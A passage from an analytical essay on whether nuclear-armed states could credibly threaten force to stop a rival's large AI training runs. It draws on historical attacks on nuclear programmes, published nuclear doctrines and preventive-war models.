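Announcing the threat early also has the drawback of giving up surprise. In Japan and Cuba, the threats surprised leaders, and Downes and Glaser think surprise threats work best when the threatener has a large nuclear advantage. A cannot use surprise to deter B from starting a project, because B has to know about the threat beforehand. Once A publishes its red line, cautious rivals may stay behind it, which would be a success even if no database recorded it. But a rival that crosses the line will already have considered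 A's arsenal and decided to go ahead, perhaps after hiding its chips or copying its models to other sites, so repeating the threat would give it little new information.

The Soviet success of 1969 suggests a more modest demand. A could insist that B join talks on limiting AI, which B could do without giving up much or admitting that it had done anything wrong. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope for something like this when they argue that mutual threats could lead to inspections. But China went to the talks and held its position for two decades. The border stayed roughly where it was during that time, whereas an AI project would keep advancing during negotiations.

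## What happened when states declared that a rival would not be allowed a strategic technology?

The closest precedent for forbidding a rival to build AGI is the effort to keep rivals from building nuclear weapons. Since 1945 several governments have declared that they would not let an enemy have the bomb, and a few have attacked reactors and enrichment plants to prevent it. Like an AI training run, a half-built reactor has not yet harmed anyone and may have peaceful uses.

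### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work and that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was running, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

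The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should back international control with a threat of war. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that it should press Moscow while only the West had nuclear weapons, because a war in which both sides had them would be a catastrophe. In the notation used earlier, he was arguing that *K*, the cost of attacking, would never be lower. He expected the Soviet Union to give way. For years afterwards he denied having supported such a threat, but he admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview and added that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

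The American government never made the threat. It had about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning Western Europe. American intelligence also thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in 1953, but the monopoly ended about four years earlier. Some Americans still called for preventive strikes in the 1950s, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, but by then the Soviet Union could retaliate.

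### American plans against China's bomb

American pressure helped start the Chinese nuclear programme. Mao authorised it in January 1955, during the first crisis over the Taiwan Strait islands. According to Burr and Richelson's (2000) study of declassified American documents, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, a second crisis in 1958 and the arrival of American nuclear weapons on Taiwan convinced him he had been right.

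President Kennedy said in private that a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable, but in public he only called the situation "menacing" and said he would like to take some steps. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, sent Defence Secretary Robert McNamara a list of options that ranged from sabotage and blockade to a small nuclear weapon. In their covering memo, they called the open use of force unrealistic unless Moscow cooperated, and noted that China might sign a test ban under pressure and then break it. In July Kennedy's envoy sounded out Khrushchev, who showed no interest and said that getting the bomb would make China more restrained.

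US officials kept planning without him. Chiang Kai-shek's son suggested that the United States fly Taiwanese commandos to China's nuclear sites, and Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would just shoot down the planes. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing. It required so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished the most careful study of the options. He thought an attack would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years, by which time China would probably have rebuilt its facilities underground, with stronger air defences. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the Americans might not know where all the targets were. He also doubted that a few Chinese bombs would change the balance of power enough to justify these risks.

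Johnson was right to worry about the targets. China's first bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson had been told might never be finished. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, which they thought a plant at Baotou was producing. China tested the bomb on 16 October 1964, although as late as August the CIA had not expected a test before the end of the year.

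That September a senior official suggested hinting at preventive action in a speech. Johnson objected that a warning would help China to foil an attack, frighten other countries and give Beijing a justification for its bomb. On 15 September President Johnson's advisers decided to let the test go ahead rather than launch an "unprovoked unilateral" attack, and he agreed. He was running for election as the peace candidate, which may have influenced him.

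### The Begin Doctrine in Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel had previously tried secret methods, including an explosion in 1979 that damaged the reactor cores at a French factory. After the airstrike, Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against it. This policy became known as the Begin Doctrine. Since it followed the attack, it could deter only later programmes.

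Scholars still dispute whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. Estimates of how much it could produce in a year were about one kilogram from the CIA, two from the Iraqis, four from the French and eight from the Israelis. Even the most advanced bomb design needs about five kilograms. Iraq would have needed five years to make that much at the CIA's rate, and less than eight months at the Israeli rate. It would also have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times without French technicians or international inspectors noticing.

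Saddam Hussein responded to the raid by expanding the programme and making it secret. He released his leading nuclear physicist from prison and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their buildings. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. Some of this history comes from Iraqi defectors, and others have accused at least one of them of lying.

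Reiter thinks Jeremy Tamsett has made the best case for the raid. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, which was so difficult that it still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, agrees that the new method was slower but finds that Iraq had no real weapons programme until Israel attacked. A decade later it was close to being able to build a bomb. The raid therefore seems to have pushed Iraq to a slower method while making its leaders more determined. It looks like a success today largely because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981.

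Begin's announcement did not deter Syria, which began secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar about twenty years later with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel then bombed the reactor in September 2007 and did not officially admit it until 2018. Syria bulldozed the ruins and did not retaliate. Israel's silence probably helped, because it let Syria's president pretend that little had happened.

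*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, says both raids caused much longer delays than the physical damage alone would have, but warns that Israel's enemies have since made their programmes harder to attack.

### North Korea calls the bluff

American presidents made clearer declarations about North Korea but did not enforce them. President Clinton said in November 1993 that the United States could not allow North Korea to develop a nuclear bomb. In 1994 North Korea prepared to extract plutonium at its Yongbyon complex, and the Pentagon drew up plans to bomb it. William Perry, then defence secretary, later wrote that the government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

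North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces near the border, many within range of Seoul. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, warned that if the United States copied the Osirak raid, the North Koreans "will be coming south". The United States and North Korea made a deal instead. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors, but the deal collapsed in 2002.

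In 2003 President George W. Bush said the United States would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea, but North Korea tested one in 2006. In January 2017 President-elect Donald Trump wrote that North Korea's planned missile capable of reaching the United States would not happen, but North Korea tested one that July. Nobody attacked North Korea after either test, and the second declaration was less credible than the first.

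The threats may have contributed to the 1994 deal, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the fuel and reactors on offer, and the freeze lasted only as long as the deal did.

### Iran

Iran received more warnings than any other country. According to RealClearWorld's *Iran's Dangerous Desperation* (2025), five American presidents had pledged to stop Iran from reaching the threshold of a nuclear weapon. On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined by striking three nuclear sites. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except possibly one.

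The possible exception is a plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, on 12 June. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started first. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

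EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA also can no longer establish how much enriched uranium Iran has, what form it is in or where Iran keeps it. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent on the day the bombing began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, while American and Iranian negotiators were still holding nuclear talks. According to QOSHE's *Trump's Iran Gamble* (2026), the United States had concentrated on nuclear sites in 2025, but this time the allies attacked Iran's leaders and armed forces, and Trump called for regime change. The attacks killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases in the region, attacked data centres in the Gulf and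 disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, argues that Iran gained new leverage by showing it could do this.

The fighting has not led Iran to readmit inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA meeting on 19 November. The agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. In its defence, Iran cites security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information.

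According to blueblaze, in *Special Roundtable on Iran*, supporters of the 2025 strikes expected that any secret attempt to rebuild Iran's nuclear programme would expose the country to another attack. They may be right, since Israeli intelligence has penetrated Iran deeply and the strikes severely damaged its nuclear plants. But the IAEA knows much less about the programme than before the bombing, and Iran's leaders now have a stronger reason to want a deterrent.

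### When do states attack nuclear programmes?

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to do either if the two countries had fought each other before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policies diverged. The evidence was clearest for past violent conflict, which had a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. A later team reran the analysis and got the same figures.

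Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941, most of them in wars already under way. Britain and its allies repeatedly attacked a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's nuclear programme, and Iraq and Iran bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Belfer Center, 2011), Braut-Hegghammer recognises only three attacks aimed narrowly at a nuclear programme, those in Norway, Iraq and Syria. States have backed out of attacks more often than they have carried them out. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi, for example, approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute.

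The United States and China, which fought each other in Korea, also have the history of war and opposed interests that Fuhrmann and Kreps describe. More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers. Two limits in their data weaken this finding as evidence that a threat over AI would be credible. They counted plans as well as attacks, so their cases include American planning against China, even though President Johnson decided not to strike. More importantly, they studied only targets without nuclear weapons, so the result cannot show how a government would react to the prospect of nuclear retaliation.

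### Did the declarations deter anyone?

Syria, North Korea and Iran continued nuclear work after an enemy said it would not tolerate a bomb. The declarations were mainly followed by force in Syria and Iran, and North Korea got the bomb. Governments that gave up nuclear work early would be harder to find in this record, for the reason given in the last section. Libya may be one of them. It surrendered its nuclear programme in December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq, though it had been negotiating with Washington and London before the invasion.

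Iran offers better evidence of partial deterrence. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007, with high confidence, that Iran had stopped work on a weapon in 2003 but continued to enrich uranium. It then spent two decades moving closer to a bomb without building one. Fear of attack was probably one reason. If so, the threats deterred Iran from building a weapon but not from taking the small steps that brought it close. Stopping short of a weapon also failed to protect Iran. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that from 2023 to 2025 the country became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. A rival might likewise attack an AI developer that had kept its training runs just below a forbidden size.

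Several of these cases also weakened the assurance that a threat needs, which is that a state that complies won't be attacked. Osirak was under international inspection when Israel bombed it, and the head of the IAEA called the raid an attack on the inspection system. Israel began bombing Iran on the day inspectors were due at Isfahan, and the 2026 war started during negotiations. Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to open their data centres to inspectors so that nobody bombs a harmless one. But if B concludes from Iraq and Iran that inspected sites get bombed too, it has less reason to comply and may decide that inspectors would only help A choose targets.

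### Could anyone do this to an American or Chinese AI project?

The table compares the conditions in the main nuclear cases with those of a large AI project today.

| Target | Nuclear weapons | Other ways to hurt the attacker | Main sites | Attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | None until August 1949 | Could overrun Western Europe | Mostly unknown to the United States | No |
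| China, 1963–64 | None until October 1964 | Could attack Taiwan and American bases | Several, some misidentified | No |
| Iraq, 1981 | None | Few, as it was at war with Iran | One | Yes |
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium for one or two at most | Artillery within range of Seoul | One main complex | No |
| Syria, 2007 | None | Missiles | One | Yes |
| Iran, 2025 | None | Missiles, threats to oil shipping | Several, some deep underground | Yes |
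| American or Chinese AI | Hundreds or thousands | Large conventional and cyber forces | Hundreds of data centres | |

None of the countries that were attacked could retaliate with a nuclear weapon. The number of sites mattered less than one might expect. North Korea had one main complex but was not attacked, because it could do terrible damage to Seoul without nuclear weapons. Iran had several sites and was attacked, partly because Israel had badly weakened its air defences and its ally Hezbollah in 2024. Attackers seem to have gone ahead when they thought they could bear the response, and few governments would think that about a war with the United States or China.

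The exceptions offer little encouragement. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when it expected that it could destroy China's tiny arsenal. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles at Israel's reactor at Dimona even though Israel had nuclear weapons, but the missiles missed, and Iraq was already losing the war.

AI is in one respect easier to attack than a nuclear programme, because the largest data centres are above ground and satellites can find them. American intelligence, by contrast, misjudged China's nuclear plants for years. An attacker could also target the supply of advanced chips, much as France could have stopped Iraq's reactor by withholding fuel. But destroying a known building would not necessarily destroy the project inside it. A model with a trillion internal numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would fit on a portable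 drive. The IAEA cannot find hundreds of kilograms of uranium in Iran, so a foreign intelligence service would have little chance of finding every copy of a model. B would still need many chips to run or improve the model, which would limit what B could do in hiding.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests in a policy brief that the stage of a programme also matters. An attack on a country that has only begun research may persuade it that the project is too expensive, while a country that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and may work faster afterwards. The United States and China already have the engineers, the methods and long experience of training large models. By this reasoning, they resemble Iran in 2025 more than Syria in 2007, although unlike Iran and Syria they have nuclear weapons.

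The precedents fit AI projects in smaller countries much better. If an American or Chinese company trains its models in a country without nuclear weapons, a rival state could attack the data centre there with less fear of nuclear retaliation, unless the company's home government has promised to treat such an attack as an attack on its own territory.

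## Do today's nuclear doctrines cover AI?

American presidents told North Korea and Iran plainly that the United States would not let them have nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state is known to have made a similar official statement about a rival's AI. Several published nuclear doctrines contain provisions broad enough to cover new technologies, but almost all of these provisions concern what a government would do after an attack.

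State B develops an AI model in a training run. It deploys the model when, for instance, its navy starts using it to track submarines, and it attacks when it uses the model to shut down state A's command systems. A threat to stop a training run concerns development, so A cannot base it on a doctrine that covers only attacks.

### Russia's list of dangers

Russia's doctrine comes closest to covering development. President Putin approved it on 19 November 2024, and the Russian Foreign Ministry published the official English text as *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). The doctrine lists ten dangers that Russia wants nuclear deterrence to neutralise. One is an adversary's "possession and deployment" of weapons such as missile defences, hypersonic missiles, combat drones and directed-energy weapons. Another is the "development and deployment"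 of missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and systems for striking from space.

Russia officially wants its nuclear weapons to discourage the development of certain technologies, but its list of them does not include AI. A Russian official could argue that it should, since a superintelligence might design a far better missile defence. The government can revise the list when circumstances change.

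But the list does not tell anyone when Russia would use a nuclear weapon. It also includes large military exercises near Russia's borders, which NATO continues to hold. Another part of the document sets out five conditions that could lead to nuclear use:

- reliable warning that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies
- the use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russian or allied territory, or against Russian forces abroad
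- action against critical state or military infrastructure that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response
- conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus
- a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border

Every condition involves an adversary that has already launched something or done some damage. An AI that crippled Russian command systems would meet the third condition, but an AI still in training would meet none.

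Being on the list may mean little, as missile defence shows. In May 2012 General Nikolai Makarov, then chief of Russia's general staff, said Russia might strike missile-defence sites in Europe pre-emptively if the situation got worse. The United States opened a site in Romania in 2016 and later another in Poland. Russia attacked neither site, and built new missiles designed to get past such defences.

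### America's "extreme circumstances"

The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first. In 2010 the Obama administration promised not to use or threaten to use them against non-nuclear countries that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it. Defence Secretary Robert Gates said this removed some of the "calculated ambiguity" in American policy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Less Ambiguous*.

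President Trump's first government kept the promise but restored some ambiguity. In its *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), the U.S. Department of Defense repeated that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", but added that these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", for example on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces or warning systems. Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary, called the wording a stabilising clarification, according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018). General Paul Selva said the Pentagon had only added one sentence to the 2010 policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, replied that there were two new sentences and that they dramatically changed what counted as extreme. The critics have the stronger argument, since the Pentagon's list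 of examples is expressly incomplete, although every example on it is an attack.

Elsewhere, the 2018 review addresses technological development. The Pentagon worried about a breakthrough that would leave American nuclear forces, or the systems that control them, highly vulnerable to attack. Strategists have a very similar fear about superintelligence. The Pentagon planned to "hedge" by keeping the ability to modify its own arsenal quickly. It did not propose attacking whoever made the breakthrough. It also reserved the right to adjust its promise to non-nuclear states as technologies for non-nuclear strategic attack evolved and spread, but that promise never covered Russia or China.

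President Biden's government used narrower language. In its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the U.S. Department of Defense wrote that nuclear weapons were necessary to deter nuclear attack and "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". It considered declaring that it would never use them first, or that their sole purpose was to deter nuclear attack, but rejected both ideas because competitors were developing and fielding non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage. Rivals' development of new weapons was therefore a reason to keep the nuclear option open, but the option was still meant to deter attacks, not weapons development. The department also acknowledged that a threat of nuclear response "may not be credible" in some circumstances, and hoped to rely on other means in those cases.

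In its 2022 review, the Pentagon did forbid one country to acquire a technology, writing that Iran "will not be allowed to obtain a nuclear weapon". The review attached no explicit nuclear threat to this statement, and the United States used conventional weapons when it attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

### The secret review of 2026

Trump's second government has not published a posture review. The Pentagon decided to carry out a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defence who leads the review, discussed it at a conference in Omaha on 5 August. He announced no change of policy and said the public would not see the result, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Admiral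 Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, told reporters the same day that declaratory policy had not changed.

The review is mainly about which weapons a president could choose. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, expects it to lead to more types of tactical nuclear weapon, which have a shorter range and a smaller yield. Colby said that using the larger weapons could cause a catastrophe out of all proportion to the dispute or, more plausibly, that political leaders could refuse to use them. His reasoning resembles Kaufmann's criticism of massive retaliation. Brett Wilkins (2026), in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*, reports that two Democratic senators urged the Pentagon on 24 November to drop the plans, arguing that leaders might consider smaller weapons more "usable".

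Nuclear weapons that are more usable might make a nuclear threat over AI slightly easier to believe, but A would still not need them to destroy a data centre. The plans could matter more in a war that had begun for another reason. Liang notes that in 2022 Colby and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on China's defence industry as well as its troops. An American planner might count a data centre that trained military AI as part of that industry.

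Colby also said of the United States and China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". He was talking about nuclear forces, but nothing in the remark suggests that he expects superintelligence to upset the balance. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (February 2025) recommended that reviews of the American arsenal take AI into account. Outsiders may never learn whether this review did, although the law requires the government to send Congress a summary of any changes to its guidance for nuclear use 60 days before they take effect.

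### Britain, China and the others

Britain's nuclear policy mentions emerging technologies directly. Like the United States, Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2021 it reserved the right to review this promise if weapons of mass destruction, or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", made a review necessary. The UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), submitted to the treaty's members that March, kept the reservation.

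AI could well be such a technology. The reservation also refers to a future "threat" rather than an attack, so Britain could invoke it before anyone had used the technology. But Britain would then only review its promise not to threaten a country, and withdrawing that promise would still fall short of making a threat. Like the American promise, the British one does not protect the United States, Russia or China, so the reservation would matter only if a country without nuclear weapons built the feared system. Even then, Britain says it would consider nuclear use only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, which include defending its NATO allies.

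China has the most restrictive nuclear policy of the major powers. When it tested its first bomb in 1964, it pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances. Taken literally, this rules out a nuclear response to anything a rival does with AI, including a cyberattack that blacks out Chinese cities. American officials do not entirely trust the pledge. In the 2022 review, the U.S. Department of Defense warned that China's growing arsenal could allow it to adopt a strategy of limited first use. Still, China would have to break with six decades of public policy to threaten nuclear use over a training run. The pledge does not limit conventional strikes.

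France reserves its nuclear weapons for the defence of its "vital interests", which its presidents deliberately leave undefined. India's 2003 doctrine promises no first use, except in response to major biological or chemical attacks. Pakistan makes no such promise and has never published a full doctrine. In 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran its nuclear planning, told visiting Italian researchers that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered much of its territory, destroyed much of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. India could do the last two without an invasion, so Kidwai's conditions extend further beyond military attack than most. But they still require India to do harm, so a computing project that might allow it to do harm later would not meet them.

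| Country | After an attack with a new technology | When a rival deploys it | When a rival develops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Nuclear use possible if the attack disrupts its nuclear response or critically threatens the state | Some weapons are on its list of dangers | Missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and space strike systems are on the list |
| United States | Nuclear use possible in extreme circumstances | A reason to keep the first-use option | A reason to keep the option and adapt its own forces |
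| Britain | Nuclear use possible in extreme self-defence | May review its promise to non-nuclear states | May review the promise if it sees a future threat |
| China | No nuclear use unless the attack is nuclear | No nuclear threat | No nuclear threat |

These policies would be more useful to B than to A. Suppose A sent a large wave of aircraft and missiles against B's data centres. If B were Russia, the attack would meet one of its five conditions for nuclear use by crossing the border, whatever the targets were. If B were the United States, it could describe the raid as a significant attack on its infrastructure. Either country could threaten nuclear retaliation in words it had published years before. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* notes that the Pentagon's 2026 defence strategy also promises the country will never be "left vulnerable to nuclear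 blackmail", and a nuclear threat over an American AI project would look like such blackmail. These statements raise *K*, what A stands to lose by attacking. A would also have to explain why it had bombed a computing project that its doctrine did not mention.

### What leaders have said about AI

Leaders have said that AI matters. In 2017 Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned. In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, in which Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This comes close to announcing the kind of bid that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to sabotage. Within days China proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI, and did not threaten force.

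When nuclear-armed governments discuss AI and nuclear weapons together, they mostly discuss the use of AI in their own command systems. The United States, Britain and France promised in a joint paper in August 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to a decision on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, welcomes this principle but notes that governments have not agreed on definitions or a way to enforce it. The principle also does not address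 what AI a rival may build.

After Presidents Trump and Xi held a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found that no written statement released after the talks included this.

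None of these reported statements treats a rival's AI development as grounds for force. Governments may have made secret plans or given private warnings, and their public positions may change if they come to believe superintelligence is close. For now, threatening force over AI development would be a new policy. A might be able to use the incident channel to ask about a suspicious training run before making a threat.

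### What vagueness gains and costs

A government could try to avoid a new policy by hinting that its existing "extreme circumstances" or "vital interests" included AI. Nuclear powers are deliberately vague about when they would use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon chose in 2018 to "retain some ambiguity", Britain says ambiguity strengthens deterrence, and Russia's official principles include uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use. An exact line would show a rival how far it can safely go, which invites salami tactics, a series of steps each too small to provoke a response. Vague wording can also cover weapons that nobody has invented yet, and it lets a president do nothing without breaking a promise.

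That last advantage is also a weakness, because B knows that A can choose not to act. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A's "extreme circumstances" include a training run, and a 20 percent chance that A would attack if they did. B's estimate of *q*, the chance of an attack, is then only 2 percent, far below the 25 percent that A needed in the first example.

B's doubt that complying will keep it safe, which a vague line increases, also changes the condition for deterrence. Let *s* be the chance, in B's estimation, that A attacks even if B holds back, perhaps because A mistakes an ordinary data centre for a forbidden project. B gains from holding back only if

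(*q* − *s*) × *C* > *V*.

If the project is again worth 100 to B and B would lose 400 in an attack, the gap between the two chances must be more than 25 percentage points to deter B. If B puts *q* at 30 percent and *s* at 10 percent, the gap is 20 points and B goes ahead. If a clearer line brought *s* down to 2 percent, the gap would be 28 points and B would hold back, even though A was no more willing to fight.

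Governments could ask rivals how they read their policies, but they rarely do so in any depth. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) hold regular talks on doctrine. The European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* describes these talks as formal presentations that do little to test how others might misinterpret a policy. A hint about AI would be especially easy to misread, since none of the five has explained whether the existing language of its doctrine applies to AI.

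A could instead announce its limit of 10²⁸ operations and say how it would respond to a violation. B would then know what to avoid, but A would lose the freedom to ignore a violation, and its own companies would come under the same scrutiny. B could announce an identical limit the next day, and if A were ahead in AI, A's companies would probably reach it first.

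## Would a nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI threaten force instead of catching up?

An AI laggard, a state that is behind its rival and does not expect to catch up in time, would lose the least from a ban on large training runs, because its own companies could not carry out such runs anyway. If it has nuclear weapons, it might hope to hold the leader back by threatening to use them.

### Why a declining state might fight now

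The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Such wars are puzzling, because war destroys wealth that the two sides could have divided peacefully. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains them as a problem of commitment. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and no higher authority will make it keep that promise.

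In Fearon's account, the weaker state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". This can happen even if both states judge each other's strength and motives correctly and the weaker one doesn't expect an invasion. For example, if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia in 1990, its control of so much oil would have given it leverage over the American economy without invading the United States.

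Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for such a war. Suppose that state A, the laggard, and state B, the leader, are dividing benefits worth 100 a year. A war would settle for good who gets them, but would permanently destroy a share *d*. Let Δ be the amount by which A's chance of winning will fall if it waits. If both states care mainly about the long run, A does better to fight now when

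Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

Suppose A has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today but would have only a 10 percent chance once B had superintelligence, so Δ is 0.4. Suppose also that the benefits are worth 100 a year and a war would destroy 20 percent of them. If A fights now, it can expect half of the remaining 80, or 40 a year. If A waits, B could expect 90 percent of 80, or 72 a year, from a war, so A would have to concede at least 72 to keep the peace and would keep at most 28. A therefore does better by fighting now. The formula gives the same result, since 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2.

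| A's chance of winning now | A's chance if it waits | A should fight only if war destroys less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 9% |
| 50% | 10% | 29% |
| 50% | 0% | 33% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

Even a state that is sure to win now and sure to lose later should not start a war that destroys more than half of what it is fighting for. A nuclear war between two states with large arsenals would probably destroy much more. If a conventional war would destroy 10 percent and a nuclear one 90 percent, then with the odds in the second row, A should attack only if it thinks the chance of nuclear escalation is below about 23 percent. Fearon's formula treats the cost of war as a single loss, so a patient state would fight to avoid almost any lasting decline. Powell's version suits nuclear war better because the damage would last for generations.

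A state that is behind in AI can threaten force without wanting a war, because the leading state may stop its AI project once it sees that its rival would gain by attacking.

Superintelligence would make the commitment problem worse. A government that breaks a treaty today may lose trade and allies, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that a state with a decisive advantage would no longer have to care. The essay gives a country that builds superintelligence alone a more than 50 percent chance of gaining such an advantage. It describes a rival's superintelligence as acceptable, even attractive, if the rival could guarantee to share the benefits and leave other countries alone.

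### Nuclear weapons as a substitute for armies

States have often relied on nuclear weapons to make up for other weaknesses. In 1952 NATO's members agreed to raise 96 divisions to face the Soviet army, but soon decided they could not afford them. In December 1954 they approved plans that depended on using nuclear weapons from the start of a major war, and by the late 1960s the United States kept about 7,000 of these weapons in Europe.

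Russia made a similar choice when its army decayed after the Soviet collapse, relying on nuclear weapons to make up for its conventional weakness while it tried to catch up. In 1993 it dropped the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and in 2000 it announced that it might use them in response to a large conventional attack. By 2010 it had begun to rebuild its army, and it narrowed that condition to attacks that threatened the existence of the state.

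Pakistan cannot expect to match India, whose economy and armed forces are far larger. After Indian officers drew up plans for quick, limited invasions, Pakistan developed Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres that can carry a small nuclear warhead for use against advancing troops. It first tested the missile in 2011.

In all these cases, the weaker side threatened to use nuclear weapons if the stronger side attacked, not if it built tanks. If A, the state behind in AI, followed these examples, it would let B develop whatever it liked and threaten nuclear retaliation if B used AI to invade or to cripple A's government. B would find that threat easier to believe than a threat to attack over AI development, since B would have to strike first. But the threat would stop working if AI allowed B to destroy A's arsenal.

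### Could AI defeat a second strike?

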